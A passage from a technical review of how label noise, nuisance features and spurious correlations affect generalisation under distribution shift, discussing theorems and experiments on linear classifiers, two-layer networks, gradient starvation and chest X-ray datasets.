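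The same formulas show what happens to the nuisance weights. Suppose that only one of the 1,000 coordinates is core, and that the label equals it, either always or with the wrong sign in 20% of examples. The wrong signs have the same effect as a core weight of 0.6 and label noise of variance 0.64. The squared length of the nuisance weights is then about:

| Training examples | No label noise | 20% wrong signs |
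|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 900 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 63 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.07 |

Even without label noise, reliance on the nuisance coordinates rises until n reaches d/2, because the smallest weights that fit the sample use nuisance coordinates that happen to correlate with the core. Between n = 100 and n = 500, the in-distribution error still falls from 0.90 to 0.50, but the error would rise from 3.1 to 6.5 if the nuisance coordinates had a variance of 25 at test time. With wrong signs, the nuisance weights keep growing until n = d and don't return to their size at n = 100 until n exceeds 7,000.

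The location of the peak depends on the model. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) finds that, at high noise, the error of nonlinear models can peak where n equals the input dimension, where n equals the number of parameters, or at both points. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) describes a linear model whose peak occurs with more examples than parameters. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports that larger training sets sometimes also worsen the performance of networks that learn, without labels, to reconstruct their inputs. In linear regression, a well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak.

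### When nuisance weights cause errors under shift

Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors that nuisance weights cause in a linear classifier. In their setting, the core and nuisance coordinates are separate, and some classifier that uses only the core makes no errors. At test time, a random shift moves only the nuisance coordinates. The shift is independent across coordinates, with mean ν_i in coordinate i and a spread of at most s.

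Let K be the number of nuisance coordinates with a nonzero weight. Theorem 1 has three conditions:

- Each of these K weights has a size between τ and M.
- The average shift opposes the weights, so that −Σw_iν_i is at least γ·Σ|w_i| for some positive γ.
- No example has a score above γτK.

If m is the highest score, the shift turns any given positive score to zero or below with probability at least

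1 − exp(−K(γτ − m/K)²/(2s²M²)).

The shift changes the score by a sum of K terms. On average, this sum lowers the score by at least γτK, while its random variation grows only like √K. With many nuisance weights, the drop is therefore large and predictable. For τ = 0.5, M = 1.5, γ = 0.25, s² = 0.001 and m = 3, the theorem does not apply below K = 24. It guarantees an error probability of at least 13% at K = 25 and at least 98% at K = 30.

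A corollary relaxes the third condition so that the bound applies to whatever share of examples have scores below half of γτK. But a shift that lowers every score can only change predictions from positive to negative. With balanced classes and an otherwise accurate classifier, it can therefore reduce accuracy to about 50% but not much lower.

The sample size does not appear in the theorem, so more data strengthens the bound only if it leads the model to put nonzero weight on more nuisance coordinates, or makes the smallest of those weights larger relative to the others and to the scores.

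Proposition 3 is meant to explain where these weights come from. It concerns the smallest-weight model that fits every label exactly, when each label is the core coordinate multiplied by a noise factor such as +1 or −1. The proposition states that if the smallest nuisance weights that reproduce the noise factors have length greater than C with high probability, then at least one nuisance weight in the trained model is of order C or larger. Intuitively, the model cannot fit a wrong sign using the core coordinate, so it must use the nuisance coordinates.

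Sanyal and colleagues add that C must be small when the labels are clean, but this does not follow. With independent Gaussian nuisance coordinates, reproducing a list of +1s takes weights of the same typical length as reproducing a list of random signs, so the proposition's condition cannot distinguish clean labels from noisy ones. The calculation from Nakkiran's formulas does distinguish them, because it covers the same model with a core of mean zero. In that calculation, wrong signs raise the squared nuisance weights from 0.09 to 5.8 at n = 900. The calculation also shows how the weights change with n, which the proposition does not.

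### The simulation with 300 coordinates

Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect of sample size on simulated data with one core coordinate, 299 nuisance coordinates of variance 0.1, and 20% of training labels flipped. They trained logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. For each classifier, they then shifted the mean of the nuisance coordinates by 0.25 (0.8 standard deviations) in whichever direction lowered that classifier's score.

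When Sanyal and colleagues trained classifiers on data with 20% label noise, in-distribution accuracy rose and out-of-distribution accuracy fell as the training set grew from about 160 to 360 examples. Across these classifiers, in-distribution accuracy ranged from roughly 56% to 72%, and out-of-distribution accuracy from about 50% to 53%. Without label noise, both kinds of accuracy rose as the training set grew, and out-of-distribution accuracy was between about 80% and 88%.

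The decline with noisy labels is only a few percentage points because accuracy was already close to the 50% floor, where the shifted classifier labels almost everything negative. The nuisance weights are more informative. Both their number and their average size grew with n, and they grew faster when more labels were wrong.

This growth may depend on how the L1 penalty is scaled. A nuisance coordinate gets a nonzero weight when its chance correlation with the remaining errors exceeds the penalty. If the penalty applies to the total loss, this correlation grows like √n, so more coordinates exceed a fixed penalty as n grows. If the penalty applies to the average loss, the correlation shrinks like 1/√n, so fewer do. The simulation's results look like the first case. A stronger penalty raised both accuracies, but at every strength, larger noisy datasets still led to lower out-of-distribution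 accuracy.

### Coloured digits and satellite images

The image experiments compare many networks instead of varying the sample size. They therefore test whether networks with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower out-of-distribution accuracy, but not whether more training data causes this.

For Colored MNIST, Sanyal and colleagues trained networks of different widths until they fitted every training label. Colour agreed with the label in 35% of examples in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% at test time. The approximate accuracy ranges were:

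| Labels flipped | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–95% | 85–88% | Positive |
| 15% | 84–87% | 53–55% | Positive |
| 20% | 83–86% | 46–49% | Negative |
| 25% | 80–83% | 41–44% | Negative |

Label noise lowered out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 30 points before the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy turned from positive to negative. A positive relation is therefore not evidence that label noise is harmless.

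The second experiment used satellite images from the Functional Map of the World dataset. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 pretrained networks, with different architectures, widths, learning rates and penalties, to recognise five kinds of site. Each kind of site was paired with a region of the world, and 90% of the training images followed this pairing. Half of the training labels were wrong. The networks were then tested on images taken later.

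Among networks that fitted every noisy label, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The two accuracies were positively correlated among networks trained on clean labels, and more weakly so among networks that early stopping, a stronger penalty or a smaller width kept from fitting every noisy label. The best of this last group reached over 50% out-of-distribution accuracy, while the networks that fitted every noisy label stayed around 40% to 46%. Early stopping therefore seems to help, although this comparison does not separate its effect from those of the stronger penalty and smaller width.

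When Sanyal and colleagues kept the label noise but removed the pairing between site and region, the relation almost vanished instead of turning negative. Their theorem, however, requires only nuisance coordinates and a shift against the weights. In the image experiments, the spurious feature probably determined the direction of the shift, because the networks had learned to use it and it no longer predicted the label in the test data.

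### How often do the two accuracies diverge?

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that averaging over very different test examples can produce the positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy usually seen on benchmarks. People often take this relation as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare.

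Suppose one model is 70% accurate on nine tenths of the shifted test set and 60% accurate on the rest. A second model, with higher in-distribution accuracy, is 80% accurate on the same nine tenths and 40% accurate on the rest. The second model's average out-of-distribution accuracy is higher (76% versus 69%), even though it is 20 points less accurate on a tenth of the examples.

Salaudeen and colleagues use a gradient-based search to find such subsets in widely used benchmarks. The search looks for examples where the positive relation does not hold, so finding some is less surprising than it would be in a random subset. It is more convincing that the examples have a common meaning, which would be unlikely if they were a random collection of hard images.

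In linear regression with a fixed penalty, Bombari and Mondelli found that when spurious features were easier to learn, the model had a lower in-distribution loss but relied on those features more. The greater reliance also raised the lower bound they derived on the loss under distribution shift.

### Why Qiao and Low found that more data helps

In the simulations of Qiao and Low, more data reduced every test error despite label noise, which seems to contradict Sanyal and colleagues. Their setups differ in several ways:

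| | Sanyal and colleagues | Qiao and Low |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 300 | 3,010 |
| Training examples | About 160 to 360 | 1,000 in the baseline |
| Examples per coordinate | 0.5 to 1.2 | 0.33 in the baseline |
| Penalty | L1, coefficient 0.1 | Squared weights, coefficient 0.0001 |
| Spurious feature in training | No | Yes |
| Test condition | Nuisance coordinates move against the learned weights | Errors in majority and minority groups, with nuisance coordinates unchanged |

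The number of examples per coordinate probably explains only part of the difference. A linear classifier can typically fit even random labels on up to about twice as many examples as there are coordinates, so interpolation was possible over the whole range in the first column and at the baseline in the second. Interpolation was not guaranteed in either column, because both penalties allow some training errors. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulation, in-distribution accuracy rose throughout, so an ordinary double-descent peak does not explain why accuracy under shift fell.

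The test condition matters more. A shift that moves every nuisance coordinate against its weight changes the score much more than a shift whose directions are unrelated to the model, as in the earlier example with a hundred small weights. With 45 equal weights, the change is typically √45, or about 6.7, times as large. Qiao and Low did not shift the nuisance coordinates, so nuisance weights added only random variation to their scores. In their simulation, more data could therefore improve the core and spurious weights without any penalty for the total nuisance weight.

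The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from simulations in which Sanyal and colleagues varied the direction of the shift. With noisy labels, when the shift was within 45 degrees of the direction that most reduces the score, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were inversely related, so one rose as the other fell. As the angle approached 90 degrees, the two began to rise together again.

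Theorem 1 proves that enough nuisance weight causes errors if the shift opposes it, and the factor of √45 follows from simple arithmetic. Sanyal and colleagues observed that L1-penalised nuisance weights grow with n but did not prove it. Qiao and Low did not test an opposing shift, so it is also an inference that their errors would have risen under one. Their theorem does not settle this because it compares the lengths of two weight vectors and does not bound test error.

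Sanyal and colleagues conclude that larger datasets do not solve the problem, but their simulation supports this only up to 360 examples, or about 1.2 for each of its 300 coordinates. With far more data, the nuisance weights in logistic regression without a penalty would shrink roughly like 1/√n, as in linear regression. But by the standard large-sample formula, the opposing shift in their simulation could flip a typical positive example until the training set reached roughly 100,000 examples.

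### Data from a second hospital

Adding a data source can create a spurious correlation even if neither source has it alone. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied this with four chest X-ray datasets of 100,000 to 243,000 images. The researchers trained networks to detect diseases using data from one hospital source, or from that source and a second. They tested both kinds of network on the same images from both sources, grouped by source and disease.

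Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of 108 cases (43%), although the added data made the training set more similar to the test set. It fell in 51% of cases when images were removed from the combined data to keep the training set the same size. The extra examples therefore helped, but often not enough to make up for the harm from mixing the sources.

An image's source correlates with pneumonia because the disease appears in 6.8% of images in the MIMIC dataset and 1.3% in the NIH dataset. Within either dataset, every image has the same source, so the source cannot help predict pneumonia. In the combined data, the odds of pneumonia are about 5.5 times as high for a MIMIC image as for an NIH image, so a network can reduce its average loss by recognising the source and adjusting its prediction.

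An image's source is easy to recognise. Compton and colleagues could identify it almost perfectly from the internal features of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals absent from the networks' training data. In two pairs of datasets, a separate network could tell one dataset from the other with 99.6% accuracy from a central patch of 8 × 8 pixels.

The errors also followed the pattern expected from this shortcut. In 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose on images that could be classified correctly from their source alone and fell on those that would be misclassified this way. For most individual diseases, the damage was greater when the disease was rarer in the added dataset. The added data nearly always helped with an enlarged heart but seldom with pneumonia, which was harder to detect. This fits the earlier result that ERM relies more on a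 spurious feature when the core feature is noisy, although differences in how the hospitals labelled images could also contribute.

Compton and colleagues then removed healthy patients from one hospital's data until the disease was equally common in both. Training on the balanced data beat training on the unbalanced combination in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, which strongly suggests that differences in prevalence caused much of the damage. But it also beat training on the original hospital alone in only 33 of those 45. Adding more X-rays from both hospitals at their original disease rates would leave the correlation between hospital and disease in place, but it could still make the network rely less on the hospital by improving its detection of the disease itself.

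Data added to correct a shortcut can also make a model less accurate on other examples. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on an increasing share of examples containing spurious correlations. Accuracy rose on examples with new kinds of spurious correlation but fell on ordinary examples without any.

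## Does learning a spurious feature hold back the clean one in neural networks?

Learning a spurious feature slows a neural network's learning of the core feature, because examples that the network already classifies confidently contribute little to further training. The slowdown is temporary if the core feature is clean, minority examples (those where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label) are a fixed share of the data, and new examples keep arriving. It can become permanent if the core feature is noisy, if there are almost no minority examples, or if the network memorises the minority examples before it learns the core feature.

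A neural network has to learn its features during training, whereas a linear model receives them as inputs. Learning them takes a minimum amount of data, even without a competing spurious feature.

### One clean feature and noise

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) works out this minimum for a small network. Each input has two patches, like the two halves of an image. One patch is the core feature, y·μ, where μ is a fixed vector. The other contains d nuisance coordinates of Gaussian noise with variance σ_p². The network applies a set of filters to both patches. Each filter computes a weighted sum z of a patch's coordinates, then outputs z^q if z is positive and 0 otherwise, with q above 2. Gradient descent adjusts the filters, while the second layer, which combines their outputs, stays fixed.

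The signal-to-noise ratio compares the length of the signal with the typical length of the noise patch:

SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d).

The outcome depends on n·SNR^q, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. When this quantity is well above 1, the network learns the signal, and its test loss is at most about six times its training loss. When it is well below 1, the network memorises the noise instead, so its training loss is just as small but its test loss stays above a constant. If SNR is 0.1 and q is 3, SNR^q is 0.001, so the boundary is near n = 1,000. Halving the SNR raises the boundary to about 8,000.

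The power q comes from how fast the filters grow. Early in training, every example has about the same influence. Let z be a filter's response to the signal and z_i its response to the noise ξ_i in example i. Gradient descent increases them at rates proportional to

‖μ‖²·z^(q−1) and (1/n)·‖ξ_i‖²·z_i^(q−1).

The second rate contains 1/n because each noise patch occurs in only one example, while the signal occurs in all of them. Random initial weights give z and z_i starting values proportional to ‖μ‖ and ‖ξ_i‖. The signal response therefore takes time proportional to 1/‖μ‖^q to become large, and the noise response takes time proportional to n/‖ξ_i‖^q. The ratio of the noise time to the signal time is n·SNR^q. Whichever response becomes large first fits the training examples, which leaves little gradient for the other.

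By contrast, the earlier memorisation calculation implies that a linear max-margin classifier trained on the same data gets half of its margin from the signal once n·SNR² reaches 1, which takes only 100 examples here. With fewer examples, the signal's share shrinks gradually instead of collapsing.

The theorem also requires the number of coordinates, d, to be very large. For q = 3, d must be at least of order n⁴ times the fourth power of the number of filters, which is more than 10¹² when n = 1,000. At that size, a ratio of 0.1 makes the signal vector 100,000 times as long as the standard deviation of a single noise coordinate. A linear classifier whose weights were one training example multiplied by its label would then make almost no errors. The data therefore contain enough information, and the network needs 1,000 examples because of the way it trains.

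*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) proves a similar contrast: non-linear networks can memorise noise at high signal-to-noise ratios, whereas linear models trained by gradient descent do so only at much lower ones. The paper also considers data with several core features, each present in only some examples, such as cows facing right and cows facing left. If one of these features is rare enough, the network learns the common ones and fits the examples with the rare one by memorising their noise. If the threshold of Cao and colleagues applied to each feature separately, learning a feature present in 5% of images would require 20,000 images in total at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1.

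### The statistical cost of choosing features

A procedure that found the exact minimum of the training loss might need much less data than gradient descent. El Hanchi, Maddison and Erdogdu (2024), in *On the Efficiency of ERM in Feature Learning*, study such a procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), for regression. ERM chooses both a feature map, which turns an input into a list of numbers, from a given collection and the linear weights on the map's output. They compare it with an oracle that is given the best map and only has to fit the weights.

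If the collection is not too large and one map is uniquely best, ERM does nearly as well as the oracle once n is large. At any given probability level, the bounds on their excess errors differ by at most a factor of two. For a finite collection, the two excess errors have the same limiting distribution, so the number of inferior maps has no effect in the limit.

At moderate sample sizes, how hard it is to learn features depends on how many feature maps are almost as good as the best one. ERM probably won't choose a map whose excess error exceeds some constant divided by the sample size n, so the set of maps it might choose shrinks as n grows. Feature learning is easy when few maps are good, because a small sample can rule out the rest.

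Suppose a regression has 1,000 coordinates, of which 10 are core, and ERM may use any 10 of the 1,000, which allows about 2.6 × 10²³ choices. With enough data, ERM still picks exactly the core coordinates with probability approaching 1. Its excess error is then about 10σ²/n, compared with about 1,000σ²/n for least squares on all the coordinates. The proof gives no useful estimate of how much data is enough. For Gaussian inputs, one term of its condition on sample size alone requires about 320,000 examples, and El Hanchi and colleagues suspect that the condition is stricter than necessary.

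Error here is measured on the training distribution, so if the core feature is noisy, the map with the lowest error uses the background, and empirical risk minimization (ERM) will find that map efficiently.

Even with a clean core feature, the result does not provide a way to find the minimum. Suppose there are only two maps, one that gives a noise-free core feature and one that gives a noise-free background, with p_maj = 0.99. Exact ERM chooses the core feature as soon as the sample contains one minority example, because the core feature fits every example and the background fails on minority examples. This happens with 95% probability by n = 300. Networks trained by gradient descent can still rely on the background after training on far more minority examples.

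### Which feature does a network learn first?

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, add a spurious patch to the input of a network much like that of Cao and colleagues, with q = 3. The core patch has strength β_c and the spurious patch β_s. A filter's response z to either feature grows at each step by an amount proportional to z², so small differences in growth rate compound quickly. If two responses start equal and one has a 10% larger growth coefficient, the slower one has grown only elevenfold by the time the faster one shoots up.

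The network learns the spurious feature first if

β_c³ < β_s³·(2p_maj − 1).

With p_maj = 0.95, this means the core feature is less than about 97% as strong as the spurious one. If β_c is above β_s, the network learns the core feature first, no matter how small the minority is. Sample size matters only if it changes the sample's majority fraction, so adding data in the same proportions leaves the order unchanged.

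Deng and colleagues prove that, once the network has learned the spurious feature, its average accuracy equals p_maj and its worst-group accuracy is zero. Their theorem covers training only up to that point, so it does not show whether the network would later learn the core feature.

### A hard signal and an easy shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, follows training for longer. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they agree, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). Neither value alone helps predict the label. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label in a fraction p_maj of examples, and the remaining values are random.

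The network has two layers of weights, and training adjusts both. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Four such neurons are enough to compute XOR. Each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a new batch of examples, so the sample size is the batch size times the number of steps. Earlier work by Glasgow showed that, without the shortcut, this kind of training learns XOR when the number of examples is about d times a power of log d.

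With the shortcut, training passes through three phases. In the first, the network's output is close to zero and all examples have equal influence. The third value is correlated with the label, so each neuron's weight on it immediately starts moving towards the sign of that neuron's output weight. Some of these weights start with the wrong sign, but correcting them takes only about √(log d/d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate.

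In the second phase, which lasts about log(log d)/η steps, the shortcut's weights grow exponentially. The weights for XOR can also grow exponentially, but they start far behind. A neuron's first two weights get a useful gradient only to the extent that they already point in the right direction, and the initial push on them is about √d times smaller. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction equals the shortcut for almost every input.

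The third phase takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have a margin of about γ and minority examples a margin of about −γ. At each step, the shortcut's weight w_s grows by roughly

η·w_s·(p_maj − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))),

so its growth slows as γ rises. Meanwhile, the bound on the growth of the XOR weights contains the factor e^(−γ), which shrinks as the shortcut becomes stronger. The network therefore makes less and less progress on XOR.

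Theorem 3.2 shows that after about log(d)/η steps, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for some large constant C, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority. As d grows, majority accuracy therefore tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. Up to small factors, the same sample size would have been enough to learn XOR without the shortcut, given suitably chosen initial weights.

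The theorem requires a minority fraction much smaller than 1/log d, so the fraction has to approach zero as d grows, but it can do so slowly. A fraction of 1/(log d)² qualifies, which is 2% for a thousand coordinates and 0.5% for a million. At that fraction, the number of minority examples still grows faster than d, yet the network misclassifies nearly all of them. This differs from the linear model with a clean core, where a fixed number of minority examples was enough to make the background's influence small.

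The condition is there because the shortcut's weight stops growing once 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) equals p_maj, or γ = log(p_maj/(1 − p_maj)). With a vanishing minority, training in the theorem ends before the weight reaches that point. The theorem therefore proves that a sample large enough to learn XOR alone is too small once the shortcut is present, but leaves open whether the network would eventually learn XOR.

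### Gradient starvation

Researchers call this kind of suppression gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. The logistic loss weights each example's influence on the gradient by 1/(1 + e^γ), where γ is the example's margin. This weight falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a shortcut gives an example a margin of 5, the example has about one seventy-fifth of its original influence, including on features that the network has not yet learned.

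*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points in a plane and a ReLU network of 500 hidden neurons. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the two classes, and the network learned to use both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate was enough to separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), other standard forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not change this.

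The horizontal coordinate classifies every shifted point correctly, so there is no minority of examples on which it fails. The gradient for the vertical coordinate keeps shrinking as the margins grow, so the loss provides almost no signal for learning it. More points of the same kind would not help, because both coordinates classify the data equally well, and even exact ERM could not identify which one would remain reliable at test time.

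### How long does the delay last?

A minority that remains a fixed share of the data limits the starvation. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculate by how much. Suppose that part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as the logistic loss allows and the rest has learned nothing. The margin is log(p_maj/(1 − p_maj)) on majority examples and the negative of this on minority examples. Each majority example then influences the gradient with weight 1 − p_maj, and each minority example with weight p_maj. Multiplying these weights by the groups' shares gives p_maj·(1 − p_maj) for each group, so the two together contribute 2p_maj·(1 − p_maj), compared with 1/2 when there is no shortcut. The gradient for the core feature is therefore smaller by a factor of

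4p_maj·(1 − p_maj).

This factor is 0.64 at p_maj = 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99. At 0.99, the core feature initially grows 25 times more slowly, but it keeps growing.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on inputs made of +1s and −1s. In one version, the core feature was the product of ten coordinates and the spurious feature was the product of four others. Such products, called parities, become much harder to learn as they include more coordinates. A two-layer network with 100 neurons received new examples throughout training. The time it needed to learn the core feature changed little until p_maj reached about 0.8, then rose sharply. Even at 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

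Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, probably because the network learned them sooner and the core feature's gradient shrank earlier. But even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning. In another version, each feature was the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which a network can learn one term at a time. In this version, the network learned the core and spurious features together instead of one after the other.

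LaBonte and Muthukumar also examined a constant minority fraction, for which they have only preliminary evidence. In an idealised model of one neuron, the shortcut's weight settles at √γ*, where γ* = log(p_maj/(1 − p_maj)), and the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

2p_maj·(1 − p_maj)·γ*.

If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut after these times, in units of 1/η steps:

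| Majority fraction | Growth rate | Time to overtake | Minority examples seen, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 18 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 84 | 0.46 |
| 0.999 | 0.014 | 570 | 0.31 |

Every step uses new examples, so the required sample size grows in proportion to training time. Making the minority 100 times rarer multiplies the required sample size by about 31. The calculation ignores other neurons and the effect of the growing XOR weight on the margins, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the times themselves.

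In simulations with 100 coordinates and batches of 5,000, several neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps (2.5 million examples) when the minority group was large enough. With the largest minorities, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

However, the shortcut remained in the network. In these simulations, its weights fell after their early peak, but not to zero, and separate groups of neurons ended up representing XOR and the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues found the same separation. In their experiments, the shortcut faded from the network's internal features when the majority fraction (p_maj) was about 0.6, but when the fraction was high, it stayed even after long training with a penalty on large weights.

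Qiu and colleagues explain this with a model in which the core feature contributes γ_c to every margin, while the shortcut adds γ_s on the majority and subtracts it on the minority. They state that the best γ_s goes to zero as γ_c grows without limit. Setting the derivative of their loss to zero gives a different limit,

γ_s → ½·log(p_maj/(1 − p_maj)).

This is the same limit as in the linear model with a statistical skew, and it is half of what the shortcut contributed before the network learned the core feature. With p_maj = 0.9, the shortcut's contribution falls from 2.2 to 1.1 and stays there, so a much stronger shortcut at test time could still cause errors.

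### Do the learned features still contain the core?

A network may base its predictions on a shortcut even though it has also learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took networks trained by ERM on biased data and refitted only the last layer, using a small dataset with little spurious correlation. This was enough to make the networks accurate, so the earlier layers must already have contained the core feature in a form that a linear model could use.

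Qiu and colleagues found the same in their own networks, where refitting reduced the weights on the neurons that represented the shortcut. They also point out that many of the networks in such studies were pretrained on other images and often contain the core feature before they see any biased data. On Waterbirds, networks that start from random weights fail to learn the birds at all. The success of refitting on pretrained networks therefore does not show that ERM learned the core feature from the biased data.

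Ye and colleagues prove that refitting works only under a condition on the noise. They analyse a two-layer linear network trained on unlimited data, again counting label noise as core noise. At test time, the spurious feature contains only noise, and someone refits the last layer to the test distribution. If the core noise σ_c² is below the spurious noise σ_s², the error after long training is at most

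1 + σ_c²/σ_s²

times the lowest possible error. If the core noise is higher, they instead prove a lower bound, which can be far above the lowest possible error when σ_c² is much larger than σ_s².

The reason is easiest to see in a network with one learned feature. Training makes this feature a mixture of the core and spurious inputs, in the same proportions as ERM's weights with unlimited data. Refitting can only rescale the mixture, not separate it. Suppose the core input has variance 1 and a true weight of 1. With a core noise of 0.1 and a spurious noise of 1, the mixture is 91% core, and the error after refitting is 0.11, close to the minimum of 0.10. Swapping the two noise levels makes the mixture only 9% core and raises the error to 1.91. The minimum is then 1.00, and always predicting zero gives an error of 2.00.

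The trade-off between the two features exists even with unlimited data, so collecting more cannot change the mixture. On Dominoes, a dataset that pairs a simple image with a harder one, Ye and colleagues found that ERM improved the pretrained features when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, and made them worse when the core feature was noisier.

Most of the experiments in which the core feature eventually emerges have a clean core feature, which is the favourable case under this condition. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the core feature determines the label exactly, and Waterbirds also has a clean core feature. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about tasks with a noisy core feature, such as diagnosis from X-rays.

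### Features unrelated to the label

Networks can also learn features that do not predict the label even in the training data. *Feature contamination* (2024) links this to failures to generalise. A non-linear network can give such features weight even with unlimited data.

Suppose an image's brightness is independent of its label and has a mean of 1. In a linear model with balanced labels, the average of the label y (±1) times brightness is zero, so the gradient at the start of training gives brightness no weight. But in a network with two ReLU neurons, one active only for waterbirds and the other only for landbirds, more weight on brightness increases the first neuron's output for waterbirds and the second's for landbirds. This raises the margin in both classes, so gradient descent increases the weight on brightness.

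This does no harm while brightness stays the same. But if the test images are much darker, both neurons' outputs fall, and both neurons may be inactive. The gradient in this example comes from the mean brightness of the training distribution, so a larger sample would estimate the gradient more precisely but not remove it. This problem does not require the nuisance feature to be correlated with the label, unlike the delay from a shortcut.

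### When a delay becomes permanent

When a network sees new examples at every step, the core feature is clean and the minority fraction is fixed, a spurious feature seems only to delay learning of the core feature. Most training reuses a fixed dataset, though, and the delay then gives the network time to memorise examples. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on fixed sets of 20,000 to 60,000 examples. When the spurious feature was strongly correlated with the label, the networks ended with poorer core features than networks trained without it. In the parity task, many runs barely learned the core feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights.

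Combining two earlier calculations gives a rough idea of how much data would avoid this. In the network of Cao and colleagues, the signal has to grow before the noise in individual examples does. Suppose that the network has already learned a shortcut, and that its responses to the signal and the noise are still near their starting values. The signal's gradient is then smaller by the factor 4p_maj·(1 − p_maj). A minority example, however, has almost twice its original influence, because the network gets it confidently wrong, so the network can memorise its noise quickly. The quantity that has to exceed 1 changes from n·SNR^q to

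2·(1 − p_maj)·n·SNR^q,

which is twice the number of minority examples times SNR^q.

With a ratio of 0.1 and q = 3, the boundary is about 500 minority examples. The total is then 5,000 examples at p_maj = 0.9 and 50,000 at 0.99, compared with 1,000 when there is no shortcut. Below the boundary, the network fits the majority with the shortcut and the minority by memorising noise, which leaves little gradient for learning the core feature. This estimate is heuristic, but it would explain why a network that learns the core feature from a continuous supply of examples can fail to learn it from a fixed set.

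In Qiu and colleagues' analysis, neurons that have specialised in the shortcut can stop receiving any gradient from the core feature. In a small network, the remaining neurons may be too few to learn the core feature, no matter how much training data there is.

The choice of optimiser can also change the result. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained three-layer networks on the task from Qiu and colleagues in which features can be learned one term at a time. Networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the shortcut, while those trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, made more use of the core feature. Adam made no difference in the *Gradient Starvation* experiment on points in a plane, perhaps because those data had no minority examples to favour the neglected feature.

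## What do experiments on real data and pretrained models show?

Neural networks can learn a spurious feature from fewer than ten training examples. A pretrained language model may need dozens of counterexamples to stop relying on one, though it needs fewer if it was pretrained on more text. Fine-tuning on more examples can increase reliance on a spurious feature if almost none of them are counterexamples. Most of the experiments show gradual trends, and even the apparent thresholds may be steep but continuous changes.

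### Learning a pattern from a handful of images

*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) tested how few examples are enough for a network to learn a spurious correlation. The experiments used three datasets, one of handwritten digits, one of clothing, and one of animals and vehicles, each with 50,000 or 60,000 small training images. In each dataset, the researchers chose one class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to between 0 and 5,000 of its training images. Some patterns were small marks, and others were random noise spread over the whole image.

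Reliance was measured by counting how often adding the pattern to a test image raised the predicted probability of the chosen class by more than 0.1. One to three training images with the strongest noise pattern were enough to raise this count significantly on all three datasets. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had a larger effect than small marks.

Ordinary test accuracy barely changed, so it did not reveal the reliance on the pattern. When test images from other classes carried the pattern, accuracy started to drop further at around 10 to 100 marked training images (roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set), so reliance was detectable before it did much harm. Some of the lost accuracy did not come from learning the pattern, because strong patterns also caused errors in networks trained without them.

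These few examples are enough partly because the pattern never appears with another class, so no minority example contradicts it. A network that memorises a marked image partly through its pattern will also respond to that pattern in other images. Memorising nuisance details usually does less harm because they seldom recur.

Yang and colleagues also analysed linear regression, where they describe a phase transition at zero marked examples. A simplified version shows what controls it. Let the core feature equal the label plus noise of variance σ_c², and let a small share p of all training examples carry a pattern of strength k. The input also has noise of variance σ_s² in the direction of the pattern. With unlimited data, adding the pattern to a test example raises its score by about

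σ_c²/(1 + σ_c²) · pR/(1 + pR), where R = k²/σ_s².

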